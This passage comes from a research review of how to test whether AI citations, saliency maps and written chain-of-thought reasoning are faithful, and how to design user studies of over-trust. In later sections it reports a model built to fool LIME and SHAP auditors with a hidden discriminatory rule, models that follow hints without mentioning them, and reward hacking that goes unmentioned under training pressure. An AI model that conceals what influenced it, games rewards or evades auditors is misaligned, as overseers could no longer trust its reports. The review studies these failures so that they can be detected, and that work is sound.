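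Wallat and colleagues devised this test and first ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took short statements from the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and planted them in three kinds of document. Command R+ then cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

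These percentages need their denominators. Wallat and colleagues built 1,344 tests with random documents, 702 with relevant but uncited ones, and 829 with documents cited for something else. Planting text can change the answer, so they kept only the tests in which the old statement reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of the total. With random documents this left 936 tests, and the model cited the planted document in 116 of them:

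116 / 936 = 12%

If none of the 408 excluded answers cited the planted document either, the rate over all the tests would be 8.6%.

So the 57% is the share of tests with planted words in which the model repeated its old statement. Wallat and colleagues describe it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which makes it sound like a share of the citations that users see. The figure may also include some legitimate citations, because the model had predicted that the documents were relevant, and some may have supported the statement before anyone added to them. A random document is very unlikely to support the statement, so the 12% is easier to interpret.

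### Subtracting a no-planting control

A planted document might have received a citation without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore run the same context without those words and subtract:

effect of planting = citation rate with planted words − citation rate without them

They tested Qwen2.5-7B on about 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five passages per question and exactly one citation per sentence. For passages that the answer had not cited, the result on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wallat and colleagues also used, was:

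52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0% − 0% = 14.0 points

The zero follows from the design. Khan and Bhuyan picked the passage because the model's original answer did not cite it for the claim. Without the planted words, the context is the same as it was for that answer, and they always had the model choose its most probable next word, so it gives the same answer again.

The control matters much more for passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Here Khan and Bhuyan show what happens if one counts a citation to the passage anywhere in the new answer:

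58/69 − 69/69 = 84.1% − 100% = −15.9 points

The 84.1% rate is weak evidence of severe post-rationalisation, because the researchers chose only passages that were already cited before the planting. The rate could therefore only stay at 100% or fall, and in 11 of the 69 cases the new answer no longer cited the passage. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied the planted words from, the rate was 9/69 with the planted words and 0/69 without, an effect of 13.0 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the original statement, so their 55% probably does not have this problem.

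In a third version, Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question before planting the words. As a control, they had to measure how often answers cited the unrelated passage without the planted words. Across all the models they tested, only 17 of 7,625 answers did. The last column of the table gives the effect of planting the words in this version.

| Dataset | With planted words | Without | Effect in points (95% interval) | Effect in a foreign passage |
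|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52/371 | 0/371 | 14.0 (10.4 to 17.8) | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 29/319 | 0/319 | 9.1 (6.2 to 12.0) | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 64/433 | 0/433 | 14.8 (11.8 to 18.2) | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 25/864 | 0/864 | 2.9 (1.8 to 3.9) | 2.1 |

The effects in foreign passages are smaller but harder to dismiss, because those passages were unrelated to the question. RAGTruth has longer answers than the other three datasets and uses web pages instead of Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its low rate. Either way, a rate from one dataset is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

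Most commercial products choose their words partly at random, so the control would not be guaranteed to be zero. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran a search agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 twice on identical contexts, and 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a particular page changed. On a system like this, a tester who finds that 14% of planted passages gain a citation needs to run the control several times before attributing those citations to the planted words.

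### Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers had trained all three from the same Qwen2.5-7B model by reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for correct final answers and not for their citations. The table shows how often each model cited a previously uncited passage after the planting.

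| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The only statistically significant difference among the twelve comparisons with the original model was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a true difference of about 7 points 80% of the time, so the tests could easily have missed smaller changes. Seven points is a large change when the starting rate is 14%. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so the training could have nearly halved the rate.

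The comparison has other limits. The agents normally run their own searches, but here they all worked from the same five passages. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 30% for the original model. And because Khan and Bhuyan had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training. Still, they found no sign that rewarding right answers makes citations more faithful. They suggest adding the planting test to the training and penalising a model when its citation follows the planted words.

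### What a moved citation shows

In the Ledger example, a few words at the end of a passage changed where the model put its citation. But this kind of change doesn't establish Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that about one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen its citation by looking for matching words. That method leads to the right article in the original context, where the citation meets all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions, and to the cartoon in the altered one. The changed citation is good evidence of surface matching in the altered context, but only indirect evidence about where the original answer came from.

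Wallat and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Their test assumes that adding irrelevant text does not change how the model produces its answer, and they say checking this would require looking inside the model.

It is also debatable whether the new citation is wrong. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the cartoon passage did contain words from the answer after the planting. They accept that the model may have been following the instruction, but they did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often that was so. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the position may have affected which passage the model cited.

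The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answers from memory and then picks the passage that best supports its answer would keep citing the Ledger article. Altering the source is the more direct test, because it changes what the answer should be if the model relies on the passage.

The gap between Command R+'s 57% and Qwen2.5-7B's 14% doesn't show that the smaller or newer model cites more honestly, because both the models and the tests differed. Cohere trained Command R+ specifically to cite, and it marks the exact words that each citation covers. Wallat and colleagues planted those words, whereas Khan and Bhuyan picked the four consecutive words with the most letters. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the planted document and keep the original, while Qwen2.5-7B had to choose one.

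Another difference is that Wallat and colleagues counted only the answers in which the old statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. Khan and Bhuyan object to this filter because the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, so their return is not evidence that planting had an effect. But the filter cannot explain the whole gap, because even if none of the excluded answers cited the planted document, the 57% would fall only to between 36% and 40%.

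### Removing the source

Many methods for tracing an answer to its sources remove text from the prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use two scores of this kind. The first is the drop in the log-probability of a claim when they remove the cited sentences, which shows whether the model needed them:

log p(claim | everything) − log p(claim | everything except the cited sentences)

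The second compares the cited sentences alone with the full text, and shows whether they were enough:

log p(claim | cited sentences only) − log p(claim | everything)

Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 0.60 with the full text, 0.06 without the cited sentences, and 0.54 with only those sentences. Using natural logarithms, the first score is log(0.60/0.06), or 2.3, and the second is log(0.54/0.60), or −0.1, so the sentences were necessary and nearly sufficient. If the model had also learned the fact in training, its probability without the cited sentences might be 0.57, and the first score would be only 0.05.

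Chuang and colleagues add the two scores, use the total to choose among ten candidate citations for each claim, and train a model on the choices. Together, these steps raised the model's score for citation quality from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. That score came from GPT-4o's judgement of whether the cited sentences support the claims, so the gain is in support. The benchmark does not measure whether the citations also became more faithful.

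Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, examined what happens when a model already knows a fact that is also in its documents. They trained models on some of the documents and compared four tracing methods' rankings before and after training. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings agreed poorly, with agreement of 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. Once the model has learned a passage's content, the passage can get a score near zero even if it supports the answer.

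Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure because a system might discard a passage that readers need to check the answer. In a test of faithfulness, though, a low score may be correct, because the model would have given the same answer without the passage. The problem is that an irrelevant passage also gets a low score.

A removal test can also fail when a single document states the same fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a report with a chart on page 7 showing that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears again in the text of page 7 and twice on page 34, so hiding the chart leaves three copies. They tested 32 questions that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly and whose evidence was repeated in this way. When they hid only the location listed in the benchmark, 93.8% of the answers stayed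 correct, compared with 53.1% when they hid every copy they had found.

The first figure shows that the model rarely needed that location, and the drop shows that many answers depended on the fact being somewhere in the document. The answers that survived both experiments may have come from memory, inference, or copies that Yuan and colleagues missed. Neither experiment can show which copy the model read.

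Abbas and colleagues tried several removal methods on the claims they had already sorted by altering the passages. One, ContextCite, removes many random combinations of text and estimates the effect of each part. It did no better than guessing at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. A method that compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, but even at its best, fewer than half of the claims it flagged came from memory. It also needs the model's internal probabilities, which the leading commercial products don't reveal.

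Removing cited items can still provide good evidence that citations matter. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested an agent that explores a network of linked facts before answering. It answered 19 of 25 questions correctly, but only 9 after they removed the items it had cited and ran it again. When they instead removed the same number of uncited items at random, it answered 21 correctly, so the drop came from losing the cited items in particular.

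The citations were incomplete, however. The agent visited about 12 items per question and cited about two, and with only the cited items available it got 17 of the 25 questions right. The large drop after removing the cited items is convincing even with so few questions, but the difference between 17 and 19 could easily be chance. Terrenzi and colleagues had also excluded the questions that the model could answer from memory, where citations are most likely to have no effect on the answer.

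### How models decide what to cite

van Dort and Heuss, who found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relies heavily on shared names when deciding whether to cite, also traced some of the steps inside the model. In one example, it receives a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, along with the question and the start of an answer. The researchers measured whether the model would rather continue with an opening bracket, which begins a citation, or with a full stop.

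Early in the network, the model marks "Uganda" as a name that appears in both the document and the question. A second run used the same question with an irrelevant document. Swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question between the two runs could restore or break the citation. Components in the middle layers then combine many signals. Disrupting just one of them could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but none could reliably produce a citation by itself.

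When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components involved in citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed on simple questions, and its answers hardly changed. This fits their view that citing can run in parallel with answering. However, the main experiments used one document at a time, so they tested whether a model cites at all, rather than which of several documents it chooses.

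Matching on names would still fit the planting results. The cartoon passage already shared "Batman" and "Joker" with the question, and adding a few words from the answer may have been enough to change the choice. Name matching could also explain why planted words had less effect in passages from unrelated questions.

A page's layout can also affect how often a model cites it. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of retrieved pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page in each pair, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version about 0.5 more times per answer than the prose version, but the total number of citations did not rise. It isn't clear which feature caused the difference, because the two versions also differed slightly in wording, and putting each sentence of the prose on its own line had no consistent effect. Selvam and Ghosh also did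 not measure whether the model relied more on the structured page or only cited it more often.

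## Testing whether highlights, saliency maps and written reasoning reflect what the model did

Researchers can test a saliency map or a written reason much as they test a citation, by changing the input picture or text, the model's weights, its training data, or the reasoning itself, and seeing what happens. Most of these tests need access to the model, so people who only use a finished product can rarely run them.

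### How a map gets its colours

A gradient map measures how sensitive a model's score is to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes it from the derivative of the score S for a class, such as "dog", with respect to each pixel x:

importance of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

An occlusion map covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the score falls:

importance of patch p = S(picture) − S(picture with p covered)

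*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over photos. The model's probability for the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object.

Gradient maps and occlusion maps can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose a picture has two pixels, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and the score is 3a + b. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the gradient map marks a. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 0.3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the occlusion map marks b. Both maps are correct, and a viewer would see either one as a coloured overlay, but the gradient map shows which pixel the score is most sensitive to, while the occlusion map shows which pixel contributed most to this score.

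Both methods can also miss evidence that appears twice. If the score is the sum of two pixels, capped at 1, and both pixels equal 1, then slightly changing or covering either one leaves the score at 1, so both maps are blank. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one. In this example, the score rises until the picture is half faded in and then stays flat, so each pixel gets 0.5.

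Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works on convolutional networks. These are image models that contain many feature maps, which are grids showing where in the picture some pattern appears. Grad-CAM usually takes the last layer of feature maps and gives each map Aᵏ a weight, the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z cells:

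αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to whiskers and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "cat", and another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −1.

| Part of the picture | Whiskers | Floppy ears | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
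| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The bottom right corner has the largest effect, and it counts against "cat", but on the map it looks the same as the empty corner beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want only the regions that support the class. A viewer may well assume that an unmarked region is irrelevant.

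Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. For two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the map has 14 × 14 cells, and software stretches it to the size of the photo. Much of the smooth contour around an object therefore comes from the stretching.

Grad-CAM is faster than occlusion mapping. It needs only one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps looked very similar to occlusion maps. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) made occlusion maps of lung scans. Covering a scan of 128 × 128 × 128 points with blocks 4 points wide takes 32,768 runs of the model.

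### Randomising the model's weights

If a saliency map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise photos, with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. At each stage they made the maps again and compared them with the originals.

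The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that stays the same can't explain how the trained network recognised one. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without a trained model.

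They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. The map gave viewers no reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing useful about zeros.

It isn't always clear whether a method has passed. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird, but its positive and negative values were scrambled. Its correlation with the original map was therefore close to zero if they kept the signs, and much higher if they ignored them. When measured by structural similarity, even Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

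Later work has weakened some of the conclusions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the model's weights are randomized. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than being insensitive to the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that even Guided Backpropagation passes on some tasks. Still, a method that shows the same picture for a trained and an untrained model on a given task is no use for explaining how the model does that task.

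Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that a map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a new image model, found that the maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees. But a program that coloured pixels by an arbitrary function of the weights would also pass, and its maps would be meaningless. Conversely, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods that failed the randomisation tests had done very well on other measures.

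### Deleting the highlighted part

A deletion test checks whether the highlighted part of an input matters more to the model than the rest. Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.90 for pneumonia, and a saliency map highlights a tenth of the image. Covering that tenth lowers the score to 0.85, while covering a random tenth instead lowers it to 0.84.

Fall without the highlighted tenth = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

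Fall without a random tenth = 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06

The highlight did no better than chance. Removing the highlighted area lowered the model's confidence, but so would removing almost any tenth of this picture. Someone who ran only the first half of the test might have reported only the drop in confidence.

A single random tenth of the picture could be unusual, so the tester should try many. If covering each of 100 random tenths lowers the score by 0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then a fall of 0.05 from covering the highlighted tenth is ordinary, and a fall of 0.15 would be strong evidence for the map. The random regions should also have the same shape as the highlight, because covering scattered pixels damages a picture differently from covering one solid patch of the same area.

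If covering the highlighted part lowers the model's score only slightly, that doesn't prove the highlight was wrong. Both lungs may show clear signs of pneumonia, just as a fact may appear twice in a document. The tester can also run the reverse test by covering everything except the highlighted part, much as Chuang and colleagues keep only the cited sentences.

The main objection to deletion is that it creates unnatural inputs. A model trained on whole X-rays has had no training examples with a grey square in them, so its score may fall because of the square rather than what it hides. A model might even classify a patch as evidence of disease, for example if a black patch over a lung looks like trapped air. Deleting words from sentences causes similar problems.

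Comparing with random regions partly answers the objection, because those pictures have holes too. But a hole in the middle of the chest may disrupt the model's output more than one near the edge, and highlights tend to be in the middle. A tester can instead fill the hole with something plausible, such as healthy tissue drawn by another model, although the result then depends partly on how well that model draws. A third option is to cover the same parts in all the training pictures and retrain the model, so that holes are no longer unusual in its input. However, the retrained model may rely on different evidence from the original, which is the model people use.

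### Planting a shortcut

In the tests so far, nobody knows what the correct map would look like. Researchers can solve this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data. For instance, they could add a small white mark to the corner of every training X-ray that shows pneumonia. A model trained on these X-rays will probably learn to rely on the mark. To confirm this, the researchers add the mark to healthy X-rays and check whether the model now reports pneumonia. If it does, a good map should highlight the corner.

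The test also needs maps from a second model trained on the same pictures without the marks. If its maps also highlight the corner whenever a picture has a mark, the method is responding to a bright spot in the picture rather than to what the model uses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks* reports experiments with a similar design. Each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate models learned to identify one or the other. The maps mostly highlighted the object that decided the label, and they differed from the maps of an untrained model. This is fairly good evidence that the methods can find a distinct object in a known place.

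Real shortcuts can be much harder to find. If one hospital has sicker patients and a scanner that produces slightly darker pictures, a model can use the overall darkness to predict disease. A heat map can't point to darkness spread over the whole picture, and may just highlight the lungs, where a doctor would expect the evidence to be.

### Tests on medical images

Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). They checked whether each method's maps marked the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar between two training runs of one network and between two different networks. Every method failed at least one test. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared how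 well seven methods and radiologists marked the location of disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists.

These results are a good reason not to use a heat map to find a lesion. They are weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because a map can miss the lesion either by misrepresenting what the model used or by correctly showing that the model used something else. Similarly, two training runs can produce models that rely on different evidence, and their maps should then differ.

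Agreement with experts has the same weakness. Gandomkar and colleagues mention a study of eye scans in which experts confirmed that occlusion maps had found the most clinically important areas in nearly 95% of the images. They call this kind of check pseudo-validation. It shows that the maps are plausible, but a map made without using the model would do just as well if it marked every obvious lesion.

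Even a faithful map shows only where the model's evidence is, not how the model interpreted it. Gandomkar and colleagues asked 36 radiologists to describe the regions highlighted on maps for 20 lung scans. The radiologists marked 41 areas and agreed on the basic label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only five. On the three benign scans the model had wrongly called malignant, most radiologists described the marked areas as nodules, so the map alone gave them little reason to reject the model's answer.

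### Explanations that hide what a model does

Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can also build a model so that its explanations look innocent. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, explain a decision by running the model on many altered copies of the case and working out which details affected the result. The altered copies often look unlike any real case, as an X-ray with a hole in it would.

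Slack and colleagues took advantage of this. Their system had three parts:

1. A detector that tells real cases from altered copies.
2. A discriminatory rule, such as one that predicts reoffending from race alone, which the system applies to real cases.
3. A harmless rule, based on an irrelevant detail, which it applies to the altered copies.

Every real person gets the discriminatory decision, but the explanation methods mostly test the harmless rule, so they can rank the irrelevant detail as most important. Adebayo and colleagues cite other work showing that people can manipulate saliency maps too.

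An auditor can get around this trick by using realistic cases. If the auditor changes only the recorded race in a real file, the detector will probably still accept the file as real. If the decision changes, race affected it, whatever the explanation shows. This check is most important when the explanation comes from the company that built the model, because the company may benefit from a reassuring one.

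### Hints that a model uses but does not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. One way to test whether this reasoning is complete is to slip a hint into the question:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint pointing to another option, such as a note that an expert chose B.
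3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The third step is essential because leaving a hint out of the written reasoning is misleading only if the hint affected the answer. Some models also change their answers at random, so a careful tester asks each question several times.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a pattern in the prompt, such as (A) being the right answer to every example question, and then give reasons that didn't mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in prompts and counted only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

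A more recent study, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), covers more models but measures something different. Mehta put misleading hints into questions for 11 models from December 2025. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding one model that scored higher on very few trials. Mehta concludes that about 80% of contextual influences go unreported.

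That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 20.7% is a share of all trials, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. Mehta counts this as an unreported hint, even though the tag didn't change the answer.

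Mehta's other counts allow a better estimate. In another 1,911 trials, the prompt warned that someone was monitoring the reasoning, which made no significant difference. Across both groups, the models didn't mention the hint in 3,008 of 3,819 trials, and they chose the hinted answer in only 382 of those 3,008. So a hint visibly steered the answer without being mentioned in at most about 10% of all the trials, and probably fewer, since some models would have made the same mistake without it. The published counts don't show how often models mentioned the hints they followed, because they combine these trials with others in which the prompt told the models to report hints.

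Mehta considers hints about a user's opinion the most dangerous, because models followed them in 45.5% of trials and mentioned them in 43.6%. But those could be largely the same trials, in which case the models would have mentioned the hints most of the times they followed them.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta takes this to mean that the models had deliberately not mentioned the hint. A simpler explanation is that the question prompted the models to look for a hint in the original text, which they could still read. Mehta acknowledges that asking about hints may have led the models to report noticing them.

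Telling models in advance to look for hints and report them raised the mention rate to 100% in the main experiment. But when there was no hint, models given the same instruction still reported a hint in 68.2% of trials. Some of these reports may be scoring errors, because the scoring searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted a sentence like "I see no hints". The instruction did more serious harm in a related experiment, where models followed misleading hints 53.2% of the time instead of 29.5% and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

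### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can change how much a model discloses in its written reasoning. Language models sometimes learn to hack their rewards by finding a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Their reasoning often describes the shortcut openly, and developers may be tempted to penalise such passages.

Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

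If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of hacking stayed about the same in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although this is only one pair of runs.

Reasoning that doesn't mention hacking therefore becomes weaker evidence that the solution isn't a hack. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are hacks, and the reasoning never mentions hacking when there was none. If the reasoning fails to mention 11.2% of hacks, a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has a 2.7% chance of being a hack. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance is 8.3%.

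### Removing or corrupting the steps

A hint test checks for influences that are missing from the written reasoning. Another kind of test checks whether the answer depends on the steps that are there. The tester changes a number in one step, makes the model answer immediately, and sees whether the answer changes.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this twice for each step. They first alter the step and leave the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the model needed it. Then they alter the numbers in all the earlier steps and compare the original step with its altered version, which shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without much support. They call the average size of the two effects the True-Thinking Score:

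score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the model's original answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. The model hardly needed this step when the earlier ones were intact, but could use it when they were altered. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would have missed this.

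Zhao and colleagues treat steps with a score of 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. They were scattered among steps that did matter, so a reader could not skip straight to the important ones.

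Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning steps preserved most of its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on shortened reasoning. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. The average length fell by a third, from 732 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 488, though they describe this as a 66% reduction.

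The measured share of decorative steps is probably too high, because the test makes the model answer immediately after the step being tested. An early step may set up an equation that the model solves ten steps later. If the model can't yet reach the answer even with the correct equation, altering the equation has almost no effect, and the step counts as decorative. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal paths, and they found that later steps tend to score higher.

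The removal experiment shows that the model can do without the early step when it reads the finished reasoning. It doesn't show that the model could have written the later steps without it, because they already contained its result when it was deleted. A more direct test would alter the early step and let the model continue from there.

Checking steps are a particular problem because people may find a passage that begins "let me verify this" reassuring. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the numbers in the earlier steps were wrong and the written check was correct, but the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. A reader could easily have assumed that the model had used the check. By adjusting the model's internal activations at the check, the researchers got it to give the right answer in up to about 51% of such cases.

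## Designing a user study that can detect over-trust

Even after a display is proven to have played no part in an answer, it takes an experiment on people to show whether the display makes them believe the answer more. The simplest kind compares answers with and without the display. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), for example, people's scores on a trust questionnaire were significantly higher when a system gave explanations than when it didn't.

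This could mean that the explanations contained information that rightly reassured people, or that any explanation reassures people. The study found no significant difference in trust between pictures, rules and sentences, but this doesn't show which interpretation is right, because all three were meant to be informative. A study can only detect over-trust if it shows some people an uninformative display.

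### The three arms

A better study randomly assigns people to see no display, a genuine display or an inert one. Every group sees some right and some wrong answers from the AI.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Inert display and no display | The effect of having something there, whatever it contains |
| Genuine display and inert display | The effect of the content |
| Genuine display and no display | Both effects combined |
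| Right and wrong answers within one arm | How well people tell them apart |

The most direct test of over-trust compares the inert display with no display. An inert display has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely to appear with right and wrong answers, so it should not raise trust. If it does, people trust this display too much, but they aren't necessarily wrong to trust citations in general, since the citations they have seen elsewhere may usually have come with better answers.

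*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) similarly distinguishes placebo studies, which compare a sham with nothing, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a sham with a working treatment. Correll and colleagues ran something close to a placebo study, since none of their arms had information that would have exposed the bar exam model's discrimination. Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) had all three arms. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and saw the model's prediction alone, with a real heat map, or with the same number of words highlighted at random.

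A good inert display is hard to build. A participant who notices that a citation leads to a page on an unrelated subject has learned something about the quality of the system. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), random explanations lowered people's stated trust in a moderately accurate system. An inert display that people recognize as inert may therefore hide the effect it was built to reveal. Researchers can check for this by asking a separate group to sort the genuine displays from the inert ones. The two kinds should also match in length and polish.

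Another option is a control text that adds no information. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the control text only repeated the AI's verdict and certainty. But participants in all of that study's arms could open the underlying evidence, so it compares kinds of explanation and can't show what the evidence itself adds.

The description of the AI also has to be the same in every arm. If only the genuine arm mentions "advanced AI", the study can't separate the effect of the display from that of those words. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested whether the description alone would change participants' expectations and performance. Participants were told that a system was adapting a task to them, while the difficulty stayed constant.

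### Varying relevance does not vary causal role

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT answered each participant's question, and software then searched Google for pages that matched the answer. Some participants saw these links, and others saw links found for earlier participants' questions, so the experiment varied whether the links were relevant. ChatGPT had used none of them to write its answers, so the experiment can't show how people respond to citations that the model did use.

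To vary only the source's causal role, researchers would need two answers with the same claim and the same source, one that the model took from the source and one that it took from memory. They could find such answers by altering the source, as Abbas and colleagues did. But participants would see the same screen for both answers, so they would have no basis for responding differently.

Whether a system used its cited sources to write an answer can affect what people believe only if something reveals it. Researchers could tell half the participants that the system added its links after writing the answer, and see whether their trust falls. They could also ask participants where they think the answer came from, or update the source between two sessions and see whether participants notice that the answer hasn't changed.

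### What to measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on how to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance, and 8 measured under-reliance, which means rejecting correct AI answers.

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
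|---|---|---|
| Trust scale | How credible people say an answer or system is | Whether they act on that belief |
| Agreement | How often final decisions match the AI's | Whether people would have decided the same way alone |
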